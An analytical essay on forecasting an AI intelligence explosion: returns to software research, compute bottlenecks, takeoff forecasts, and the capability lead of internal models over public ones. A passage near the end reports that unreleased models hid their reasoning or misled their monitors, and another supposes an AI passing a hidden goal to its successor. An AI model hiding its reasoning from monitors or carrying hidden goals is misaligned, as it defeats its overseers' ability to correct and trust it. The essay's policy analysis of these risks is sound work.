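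### The feedback loop

Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by how much research a developer can get out of a given number of chips. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers of the same ability. Let E be research effort, the total work that researchers put in, whether they are people or AI systems. Then

growth rate of A = k × E^a / A^b

where k is a constant. The exponent a shows how much extra effort helps. It is normally below 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. If a is 0.6, doubling the effort makes A grow about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent b shows how quickly ideas get harder to find. If b is 0.5, then each time A doubles, the same effort yields only 71% of the previous growth rate.

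While people do the research, E rises mainly when companies hire. Once AI does it, E rises in proportion to A, because better software supplies more AI labour. Putting A in place of E gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(a − b)

Progress therefore accelerates if a is greater than b, which is to say if the ratio a/b is above 1. It slows down if the ratio is below 1, and at exactly 1 the software keeps doubling at a steady pace. For example, suppose that the first doubling takes 4 months and b is 0.5:

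| a | Ratio a/b | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.1 months | 30 months |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 4 months | 40 months |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 7.5 months | 56 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. Each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before if the ratio is 1.2, and about 7% more if it is 0.8.

The example assumes that the company buys no more chips and hires no more people, that AI can do every research task, and that a and b never change. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* stresses the assumption about chips, because research effort could rise faster than software improves if the supply of chips grew.

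### Explosion and fizzle

Forecasters call accelerating progress an explosion and slowing progress a fizzle. In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, Davidson illustrated both with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After three papers, it has doubled its software's efficiency, so two copies can run on the same chips. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two copies finish in two months, and progress has sped up. If it takes eight papers, they need four months, and progress has slowed. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress fizzles only if each doubling takes more than twice as much work as the last.

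Taken literally, the equation implies the absurd result that, with a ratio of 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into five years. Real software must have some maximum efficiency, so the acceleration in an explosion would eventually end. Some kinds of improvement could run out early. For instance, if the low-level code that runs a model on its chips is already 50% efficient, it can improve at most twofold.

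Even a fizzle can be faster than today's progress. If algorithms now become three times as efficient each year, their efficiency doubles about every 7.6 months, and ten doublings take 76 months. The fizzle in the table completes ten doublings in 56 months and doesn't slow to today's pace until about the tenth. A fizzle also wouldn't stop AI progress, because in reality companies would keep buying chips.

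The speed at which takeoff begins matters as well as the ratio, and it depends on how much labour AI adds when it takes over the research. In a rough calculation, Davidson supposed that the chips used to train a model could run it for 40 million steps a second. Even if the model needed a thousand steps to match one second of a person's thought, this would be like having 40,000 researchers who never sleep, at a time when AI companies had hundreds. He considered it a real possibility that software would then improve ten times as fast as before. The first doubling would take about three weeks, and all ten doublings would take about 6 months with a ratio of 1.2 or 10 to 11 months with a ratio of 0.8. For a government trying to respond, the difference between those ratios is much smaller than the difference between a tenfold jump at the start and no jump at all.

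### Estimates of the ratio

Researchers estimate the ratio a/b from the years when people did the research. If software improved at a steady rate while research effort grew, the extra effort must have just offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In that case, a/b equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if efficiency and effort both doubled every year, the ratio would be 1.

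Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made this comparison for several areas of machine learning and computer science in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They estimated that the ratio was between 1 and 4, and concluded that the feedback loop would probably overcome diminishing returns. AI systems that had fully automated AI research might then create far more advanced ones within months, using the same chips.

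Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimated how much progress would result. Their central figure for the ratio was only 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They guessed there was about a 60% chance of more than three years' worth of AI progress in under a year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years' worth. A reader on LessWrong objected that many of the inputs were themselves guesses, some obtained by asking five employees of AI companies, and worried that the formal presentation would make the forecast look better founded than it was.

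Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated the ratio separately for different kinds of AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) compares their figures with his own and with an estimate for computer chess by Ege Erdil and colleagues.

| Estimate | Based on | Central ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
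| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the compute needed to run language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | None given | 1 to 4 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges extend well below it. The forecast depends heavily on which estimate is used. If the first doubling takes 4 months and b is 0.5, ten doublings take 53 months at the ratio for chess and 14 months at the higher ratio for language models.

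Most of the other estimates track how much less compute it takes to *train* a model of a given ability, but Tadepalli argues that the size of an automated workforce depends on how much compute it takes to *run* the models. His main source is the fall in the compute that models need to reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Researchers inferred this fall from the prices of freely available models, and it implies that efficiency rises about 3.2-fold a year. Because the figure comes from a few models over a short period, he averages it with three estimates based on training, which lowers it to 2.5-fold. Staff numbers at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year, so the ratio is barely above 1. With the GPQA figure alone, it would be about 1.4.

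### When AI cannot yet do everything

The simple equation assumes that AI can do every research task. In Tadepalli's model, AI can never do quite all of them, and an explosion requires both efficiency, as above, and capability to improve quickly. He defines capability as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks with less and less computing power, but people still have to do the rest, which limits how fast the research can go, as under Amdahl's law. If only capability improves, AI learns to do more tasks, but the company's chips can still run only the same number of AI workers, now spread over more tasks. Tadepalli separates the two because a simpler model treats quantity as a substitute for quality. It implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development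 of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Nobody has a full list of the tasks in AI research, so Tadepalli measures capability using METR's time horizons. He estimates how research work is divided between short and long tasks, and calculates that each time the horizon doubles, AI becomes able to do about 60% of the work that still required people. By this measure, capability is improving more than fast enough, since its return must also exceed 1 and his central estimate is 3.45.

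Tadepalli then ran the calculation 200,000 times with different plausible inputs. An explosion occurred in 49% of the runs. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor to estimate one. He is more confident in the finding that efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of the runs.

Even that result assumes that long tasks are the difficult ones. If research taste improves more slowly than time horizons, as Greenblatt thinks, capability could be the weaker condition after all.

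In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI already speeds up AI research enough for the improvement to sustain itself, while people still do much of the work. They calculate that for this to happen, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, their measure of AI's ability, would have to raise the productivity of AI research by 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

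The recent figure seems to be lower than 15%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. If AI has since made Anthropic's researchers four times as productive, as they reported in the spring of 2026, each point raised their productivity by about 9% on average. An average of 15% would have required a gain of about ninefold. The fourfold figure is itself probably too high, and it covers only people's work.

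However, the 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest points were probably worth more than the first. The 15% threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both triple each year. They cite another estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would lower the threshold to about 7%. The loop would then already be self-sustaining if the staff's reports were accurate.

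### Whether labour can replace chips

All of these estimates leave out the chips needed for experiments. The number of chips would stay the same while AI labour soared. Whether that prevents an explosion depends on how well labour can make up for a shortage of computing power.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked at the past behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for evidence of how easily computing power and researchers can replace each other. Between 2014 and 2024, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If replacing one with the other is easy, companies should have responded by using much more computing power per employee. Economists measure this response with the elasticity of substitution. Plentiful labour can make up for scarce chips if the elasticity is above 1, but if it is below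 1, extra labour runs into a limit that only more chips can lift.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity in two ways. When they counted computing power itself, the elasticity was 2.58, which means that a company whose wages doubled relative to the price of computing power would use about six times as much computing power per employee. An explosion would then be possible, as long as a/b exceeded 1.

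But larger models may require larger experiments. Whitfill and Wu therefore also counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its biggest models. Such experiments became more expensive, even as chips became cheaper, because the models grew quickly. With this measure, the elasticity was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing unless the company also runs more experiments. Software could then improve explosively only if ideas became easier to find as software got better, which Whitfill and Wu think is fairly implausible.

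The data, 27 observations from four companies, are too weak to decide between the two results. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, so their second method in effect holds constant the number of experiments, which it is meant to study. They acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

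The truth may also lie between the two. If the elasticity is exactly 1, as in Greenblatt's formula for the overall speedup, extra labour still helps, but only in proportion to its weight. Greenblatt gives labour a weight of 0.55, so an explosion would require a/b to exceed about 1.8. Of the central estimates in the table, only the one for language models is above that.

Davidson considers the need for experiments the strongest objection to rapid software progress, but not a decisive one. Human researchers waste many experiments. Automated researchers with plenty of time could waste fewer by finding bugs before a run, stopping it once the result was clear, and spending the equivalent of months analysing the data. They could also concentrate on improvements that need few chips, such as better prompts and tools. Eth and Davidson add that more efficient algorithms have reduced the computing power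 experiments need and could continue to do so.

This last reply holds only if small experiments remain informative. Suppose algorithms become ten times as efficient, and the company uses them to build a much more capable model. If researchers must test each new idea at close to the size of that model, they can run no more experiments than before, because the efficiency gain has gone into making the model and the experiments bigger. The disagreement between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates is therefore largely about how well researchers can predict a large model's behaviour from a small one.

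For now, extra AI labour seems to run out of useful things to try. In July 2026, METR published a study of agents that tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found the first improvements cheaply but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. People who work on the same problem estimated that their own labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% of speedup. The agents' results come from a single run, and a more capable model might keep finding improvements for longer. Still, these results are a reason not to assume that a million copies of today's models would get as much done as a million researchers.

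### Scale, training time and data

Better algorithms may themselves depend on a growing supply of chips. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that, for the initial stage of training, algorithms became about 2.5 times as efficient each year for the largest models but only 1.5 times for small ones. Some new methods, in other words, help mainly when a company also has more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

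capability = min(A, T) × T

Here T is training compute. If T is 100, better algorithms raise A, and capability rises with it until A reaches 100. Automated researchers could keep inventing better methods after that, but those methods would add no capability until the company got more chips.

Cunningham and colleagues also offer the reply that companies may have discovered methods that suit large computers because they kept buying larger computers. A company with a fixed number of chips would have good reason to look for methods that use those chips better, as university researchers already do. This is plausible, but the historical data cannot confirm it, since the leading developers have never had to work for long without more computing power. If the reply is wrong, estimates of a/b from the past decade are too high for a takeoff with fixed chips, because some of the gains attributed to algorithms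 also required more compute.

Training also takes time. A company can invent ten improvements in a week, but it may need months to train a model that includes them, and its automated researchers do not get better in the meantime. If each model took three months to train, there could be at most four generations in a year.

Davidson replies that a company making very rapid progress would shorten its training runs. If its algorithms became 10,000 times as efficient, it could train a new model for three months and get the full benefit, or train it for one month, still get a 3,333-fold improvement, and have the new model two months earlier. Many improvements also do not require training from scratch. Fine-tuning often uses less than 1% of the original compute, and better prompts and tools need no training.

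The AI Futures Project nevertheless changed its model in August 2026 to account for training time. Earlier versions had in effect let the leading developer's model benefit from each software improvement immediately. The new version simulates the training run, so an improvement has no effect until a model that includes it has been trained. This made the forecast takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. The forecasters had published several versions before they noticed the omission, and one of them, Brendan Halstead, took this as a sign that they might have missed other delays.

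Data may be a more serious limit. Cunningham and colleagues discuss an argument that most apparent progress in algorithms is really progress in data. Companies have filtered out poor text and paid for large amounts of specialised training material. They can probably gain from filtering only once. If the rest of the progress depended on people writing examples and grading answers, adding automated researchers would not speed it up much.

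But AI may be able to produce much of that material itself, for instance by designing exercises that companies use to train new models by trial and reward. This is easiest for work that a computer can check, so a shortage of data might slow progress in medicine or law while AI research still accelerates. Eli Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, allows somewhat for a data shortage in his forecasts of when automation will arrive, particularly because companies may not be able to rely fully on AI-generated data.

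### Forecasts of takeoff

The most detailed forecasts of takeoff come from the AI Futures Project. In its model, the speed of takeoff depends mainly on research taste. Once coding is automated and the number of chips is fixed, writing code faster helps less and less, but better taste continues to help. If AI's taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, each doubling of its abilities takes less time than the last, even if nothing else improves. Otherwise the acceleration tends to die out, and superintelligence doesn't arrive until more chips are available. The simulations include both outcomes, and in the fastest ones superintelligence arrives within months of AI matching the best human researchers.

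In December 2025, Lifland gave these odds of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within a given time:

| Time from Automated Coder to superintelligence | Lifland's model | His own forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Under 3 years | 43% | 60% |

He defines superintelligence as an AI that, at virtually all intellectual tasks, leads the best people by twice as much as they lead the typical professional. His forecast is faster than his model's mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on the rest of the economy. Given a year or more, AI might design better chips and help manufacture them. AI companies might also switch to research that needs fewer experiments. He thought unknown obstacles would probably slow takeoff, but by less than these factors would speed it up.

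In August 2026, Halstead set a minimum takeoff length of six months in a quarter of his simulations, in case some research steps can't be rushed. He also capped takeoff at two, five or ten years in most simulations, because he thinks automated chip research would make a takeoff of more than five years quite unlikely. His takeoff ends when AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks, which is a lower level than Lifland's endpoint.

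Halstead chose round numbers for the limits, based on judgement, and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo has said that he trusts their model less on takeoff than on timelines. That seems right, because forecasters can extrapolate timelines from trends, but nobody has seen a field of research in which the supply of labour suddenly grew a thousandfold while everything else stayed the same.

Other forecasters have considered a milder acceleration. In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, AI experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave 8%. METR has since estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. This makes both forecasts look low, although a doubling at one company is still short of a tripling across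 the frontier.

### The measurement that would settle the ratio

Tadepalli calculates that knowing how quickly the leading developers' software is becoming more efficient would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in his model, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. An explosion never happened in the fifth of his simulations with the slowest efficiency gains, but it happened in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

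Outsiders cannot directly observe how much software improves AI models each year. They usually estimate it by comparing how much better models have become with how much more computing power went into them, and attributing the rest of the improvement to software. These estimates are uncertain because developers have published little about the compute behind their models since 2024. They range from a 3.5-fold to a tenfold annual gain across all stages of training, even before accounting for the effects of scale. Developers know how much compute they used, so they could measure the gain directly.

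Outsiders would also have to measure research effort. Ho and Whitfill describe existing measures of both inputs and outputs as very imperfect. Headcounts often include sales and office staff, and they leave out AI labour, which is growing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had increased 100-fold in six months. Outsiders who counted only people would underestimate how much research effort had grown, and so overestimate the ratio.

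Labour and chips increased together in past AI research, so even a perfect measurement of it would not directly show what happens when only labour increases. A developer could test this by randomly varying how much AI labour and experiment compute each research team gets. If teams with ten times the AI labour but the usual chips made hardly any more progress, Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic estimate would look right. Such a trial would be expensive, and it could test only the AI systems available at the time. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper substitute. They would ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both. The answers would be guesses, but they would come from people who decide every week which of the two they need more.

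## How far internal models could pull ahead of public ones

The faster AI improves, the more it matters how long a developer keeps a new model to itself. The internal capability lead, in months of progress at the ordinary pace, is

lead = delay × pace

The delay is the number of months between when staff can use a model and when the public can. The pace is the speed of AI progress as a multiple of its usual speed. Multiplying the two gives the lead, measured in months of progress at the usual pace. With a four-month delay, the lead is 4 months at the usual pace, 12 months at three times that pace and 40 months at ten times. For scale, the table lists a model released about that many months before Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) for each lead, using release dates from Epoch AI.

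| Pace of progress | Lead after a four-month delay | Model about that far behind Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4 months | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
| Three times | 12 months | Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) |
| Ten times | 40 months | GPT-4 (March 2023) |

The same release practice can therefore be harmless under one forecast and dangerous under another. With a 4-month lead, a government that tests public models has a fairly good idea of what the internal ones can do. With a 40-month lead, the government would be like someone in June 2026 who had to decide how to regulate Fable 5 but had only used GPT-4.

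The formula gives the average lead. Suppose a company finishes a new model every six months and releases each one four months later. For two months after each release, the public has the company's best model, so the company has no lead. Then the company finishes the next model and is six months ahead until it releases that one. Over the cycle, its lead averages four months.

If progress were fast enough, even a company that didn't want its internal models to be ahead of its public ones would end up with a lead, because safety testing takes time. At ten times the usual pace, one month of testing before release would put the internal model ahead by what would usually be ten months of progress.

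### The delay for Claude Mythos

The delay is easiest to establish for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic saw signs early in training that the model would be unusually capable. Its *System Card* (2026) says that the company therefore spent 24 hours reviewing the model's alignment before allowing wide internal use, a step it had not taken with any earlier model. Anthropic announced the model in April but gave it only to organisations that maintain important software, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, calls it the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 that a developer initially kept from the public altogether.

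| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who had access |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic begins wide internal use of an early Mythos Preview | Staff |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | Staff and selected partners |
| 9 June | Anthropic launches a newer model as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The public (Fable 5) and selected partners (Mythos 5) |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends outside access to both, and later restores it | Staff, until access resumes |
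| 1 September | Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | The public (Fable 5.1) and vetted users (Mythos 5.1) |
| November | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 | The public |

The group of partners grew from a few organisations in April to several hundred, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*. The public never got Mythos Preview itself, but 15 weeks after staff began using it in February, the public got Fable 5, which was slightly more capable. At the ordinary pace of progress, that is a lead of about 3.5 months. If Anthropic was already improving its models twice as fast as before, as METR later estimated, the lead was equivalent to about seven months of progress at the earlier pace.

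Epoch AI's index provides a rough check on how far Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's public models. In the index's mid-2026 data, Fable 5 scores 161.0, and Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best public model in February, scores 155.6. At the recent trend of 14 points a year, that difference equals a little under five months of progress. Mythos Preview was somewhat weaker than Fable 5, so it was probably about four months ahead of Opus 4.6.

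Mythos Preview's lead over the best public model from any company didn't last long. Anthropic's staff had been using it for two months when, on 23 April, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores about the same as Fable 5. But a general index can understate a model's lead in one field. On tests of exploiting software flaws, Mythos 5 did far better than Claude Opus 4.8, which was released publicly in late May, but only modestly better than Mythos Preview. So Anthropic's public models were still well behind Mythos Preview at this three months after staff began using it.

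A developer can release models frequently and still hold back its best one. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 to the public while limiting the more capable Mythos Preview to staff and partners.

### What the public version leaves out

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Fable 5 comes with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. When a customer of Anthropic's chat apps asks Fable 5 about hacking or most topics in biology and chemistry, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic found that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

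The classifiers also cover work that would speed up frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips. Anthropic explains in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that it does not want to help other developers build equally dangerous systems that might lack the same safeguards. It says most AI research is unaffected.

A developer can release a model and still keep its most consequential use in-house. Lawyers and programmers have had nearly all of the model's abilities since June, but an engineer at a rival company who wants help with a large training run gets Opus 4.8 or a refusal. Engineers at Anthropic can use the full model for this work, so the public delay has continued there even after the release.

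### Reports of much stronger models

The lead may have been considerably larger by November 2026. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November) that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told Axios that the models were difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some of the most advanced models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them.

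Staff at both companies were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. Some thought the safety problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. One proposal was to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell products based on them, for example in science and business. Customers would get some of the benefits, but outside researchers could no longer test the models directly.

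OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security. Delaying a release widens the lead if the company's staff keep using the model, whereas delaying training makes the staff wait too and gives the public time to catch up.

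The report is good evidence that the lead worried many insiders, but it does not show how large the lead was. "Far more powerful" could mean six months of progress or two years. The sources were anonymous, and those who wanted training to stop had a reason to stress how powerful the models were.

Published results confirm that the companies had very capable unreleased models. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other mathematical proofs. On 30 November, Anthropic published an internal Claude model's results on lattice cryptography, a type of encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Two days later, Google DeepMind announced that AI agents using an internal version of Gemini 4 had proved one case of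 the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory.

Such results are hard to convert into a lead of some number of months over public models. A developer can use far more computing power on one famous problem than a customer would, so some of the success may come from the extra computing power rather than the model. Google DeepMind had already released other versions of Gemini 4, so its internal version may have been only slightly better. Waiting to see when a public model can repeat the proofs would not help, because later models may have been trained on them. A fairer test would give internal and public models the same unsolved problems and the same amount of computing power, before anyone publishes an answer.

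### Why companies withhold models

A company can release a model and still restrict competitors from using it for research, as Anthropic does with classifiers. But it might worry that rivals will get round the classifiers or copy the model by *distillation*, which means training another model on its answers. Anthropic says it has found large-scale attempts to distil Claude to train competing models in authoritarian countries. Not releasing the model is the surest protection, because outsiders can't distil a model they can't query.

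Safety concerns also lengthen the delay. Anthropic said in April that it would release a model as capable as Mythos Preview to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards, which took two months to build. Before launching Fable 5, it paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards on almost any request. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, although Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. More capable models will probably need stronger safeguards, which may take longer to build.

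Governments can further delay public access. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were suspended three days after their launch, following a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*.

Serving a model to the public also takes a lot of chips. Anthropic charged $10 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that customers sent to Fable 5 and $50 per million that the model generated, less than half the price of Mythos Preview. This suggests that the earlier model would have been expensive to offer widely. Even with Fable 5, Anthropic was unsure it could meet demand, so it planned to include the model in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks and then charge extra until it had more capacity. If AI becomes much better at research, the chips that serve customers will become more valuable for running automated researchers.

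### Why they release them

The most obvious reason to release a model is revenue, which companies need to buy the chips that train the next one. Anthropic also has public shareholders, having listed its shares in 2026. To release Fable 5 quickly, it accepted safeguards that also block some harmless requests. Several of the employees who spoke to Axios feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety, so they worried more about models coming out too soon than too late.

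Competition adds to the pressure to release models. If Anthropic had kept Mythos-level models from the public until the end of 2026, many customers could have switched to OpenAI, which had a model of similar general ability on sale in April. Leaks can also shorten a lead. Employees who change jobs take ideas with them, and a thief who copied a model's weights could publish them. But a government that stole the weights would probably keep them secret, which wouldn't give the public a better model.

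The balance between these incentives depends on the forecast. If progress continues at the ordinary pace, a company that withholds a model loses several months of sales and gains little, because the model will soon be out of date. If the model makes research ten times as fast, those months could bring years of progress, and the company might accept the lost sales. A faster pace would then both lengthen the delay and increase the progress made in each month of it. For example, if the pace rose from 1 to 10 and the delay from four months to eight, the lead would grow from 4 months of ordinary progress to 80.

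But companies with plenty of revenue can buy more chips, and investors may not fund a developer that has stopped selling its best product. So even a company that expected a fast takeoff might prefer to sell a restricted version, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, than to sell nothing.

### Leads over rivals

A company can be far ahead of the public without being ahead of its competitors. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI develop equally good models at ten times the ordinary pace, and both withhold them for four months. Each would then be 40 months of ordinary progress ahead of the public, but level with the other. A government might be badly surprised by what either company could do, but neither company could easily use its model to dominate the other.

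Leads over rivals have usually been short in recent years. GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's early reasoning model o1, lasted not much more than three months. A company that withholds its best model for longer than three months or so can expect a rival to release something as good, unless its rivals are withholding theirs too.

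A three-month lead would be a much bigger advantage if progress were faster. If two companies both improved their models at ten times the ordinary pace, a three-month lead would amount to 30 months of ordinary progress. The company behind would still match the leader's current models in three months, but a lot could happen in that time.

Epoch AI can rank only models that outsiders can test, so its data do not show which company has the best internal model. Two companies that release equally good models on the same day may have unreleased models that differ greatly in capability. As companies withhold more, the public ranking will become a less accurate measure of which companies have the best models.

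Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit how far the public can fall behind, because their developers cannot take them back. Epoch AI found that between January and mid-2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. The average gap was 8 index points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. But OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so the open-weight models may have been more than four months behind.

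If the leading companies stopped releasing models, the public would increasingly depend on open ones. Adding Epoch AI's four months to the three and a half months that Anthropic took to release a Mythos-level model puts internal models seven or eight months ahead of open ones at the ordinary pace of progress. That lead would probably grow, since developers of open models could no longer distil the newest closed ones. It would grow fastest if only the leading companies had automated their research. If they progressed at ten times the ordinary pace while everyone else kept to it, their lead would grow by nine months each month.

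### What developers could disclose

Outsiders can calculate the delay for Mythos Preview because Anthropic published the date on which its staff began using the model, 24 February. If every developer did the same for each new model, outsiders could calculate the delay for the whole industry. Publishing these dates when the models are released would probably reveal little to competitors. But the dates would not cover models that a company never releases, which could account for most of the lead.

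Outsiders would also need to know how capable the best internal model is. Anthropic has published scores for Mythos Preview (158.9) and Mythos 5 (161.3), but only on its own version of Epoch AI's index. It would be better for an independent group to test each company's best internal model on the public index every three months and publish only that model's lead over the best public model. If the internal model were 7 points ahead and scores usually rose 14 points a year, the lead would be six months.

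Companies might object that publishing even one score would help their competitors. A score would not reveal how a company built its model, but a large lead might alarm rivals and make them race harder. Companies could reduce this problem by giving the results to a government first and publishing them later.

The tests would also have to be hard enough to reveal a gap between internal and public models. If both models can solve nearly every problem on a test, their scores will be similar even if one is much more capable. METR gave Mythos 5 38 of its most difficult software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities. It thought a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

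Finally, the figures would have to be recent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says that the company's August risk report covers its models as of 15 July. A gap of a few weeks matters little at the ordinary pace of progress, but at ten times that pace, a month-old figure would miss what would ordinarily be ten months of progress.

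## How the ranking of internal and public use changes with the forecast

The forecasts of timelines, takeoff and the internal lead combine into four main cases. AI could start doing nearly all AI research early (say, by 2030) or late (around 2045). Takeoff could then be fast, with progress reaching ten times its ordinary pace within a year or two, or slow, with progress never going much beyond twice that pace. METR's October 2026 estimate for Anthropic was already about twice the ordinary pace, so the slow case is roughly a continuation of the leading company's present pace. The table gives the lead in months of ordinary progress, calculated by multiplying the pace by a four-month delay between staff and public access.

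| Automation | Takeoff | Internal lead | Warning for outsiders | Use with more risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Fast | About 40 months | A few years at most, then almost none | Internal |
| Early | Slow | About 8 months | A few years at most, but years more afterwards | Probably public |
| Late | Fast | 40 months or more | Decades, then almost none | Internal |
| Late | Slow | About 8 months or less | Decades, and years more afterwards | Public |

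The ranking of internal and public use is the same in both fast cases and nearly the same in both slow ones. The date of automation mainly changes how long outsiders have to prepare.

In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra separates when AI could automate research from how much faster research would then go. She supposes that by mid-2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists in fields such as batteries, materials and spacecraft, and asks how many years' worth of progress those fields would then make each year. People who expect a fast takeoff think AI would first spend months improving itself, then produce centuries' worth of technology within months or less. Others think AI would also have to automate physical work, such as making chips, which would be slower and visible to outsiders. They still expect the world to become unrecognisable within years, which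 is much faster than the slow case in the table. Cotra suspects that most sceptics expect research to speed up only modestly, or just to avoid stagnating.

All three groups could agree on 2028. But a country with a six-month lead in AI could probably impose its will on everyone else if that became a lead of centuries in weapons, and could not if it became a lead of seven months.

### The four cases

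*AI 2027* describes the early and fast case. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calculates how quickly such a takeoff might go. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic are among its coauthors. The calculation uses Ho and Whitfill's estimates of the ratio that determines whether software progress accelerates. If the ratio stayed constant and nothing else held up the work, progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half of full automation.

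In a fast takeoff, outsiders would learn of dangerous abilities late. Suppose that the ability to break into most banks lies 20 months of ordinary progress beyond the best public model. In a slow takeoff, internal models are 8 months ahead of public ones and still need 12 months of ordinary progress. At twice the ordinary pace, that takes 6 months, which a government that notices the trend in public models can use to warn the banks. In a fast takeoff, internal models are 40 months ahead and passed that level 2 months ago.

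If automation comes early but takeoff is slow, AI does most of the research while a shortage of chips or data holds back the pace. Rival companies, banks and governments have models nearly as good as the best internal ones. Public use then probably carries more risk than internal use, because far more people use the public models and some of them are malicious. But internal use is nearly as risky, because an AI in charge of research could pass a hidden goal to its successor even if each new model took a year to build. Someone who worries mainly about that might rank internal use as the greater risk even in this case. However, people would have longer to find the hidden goal, and outside researchers could look for it in a public model of similar ability.

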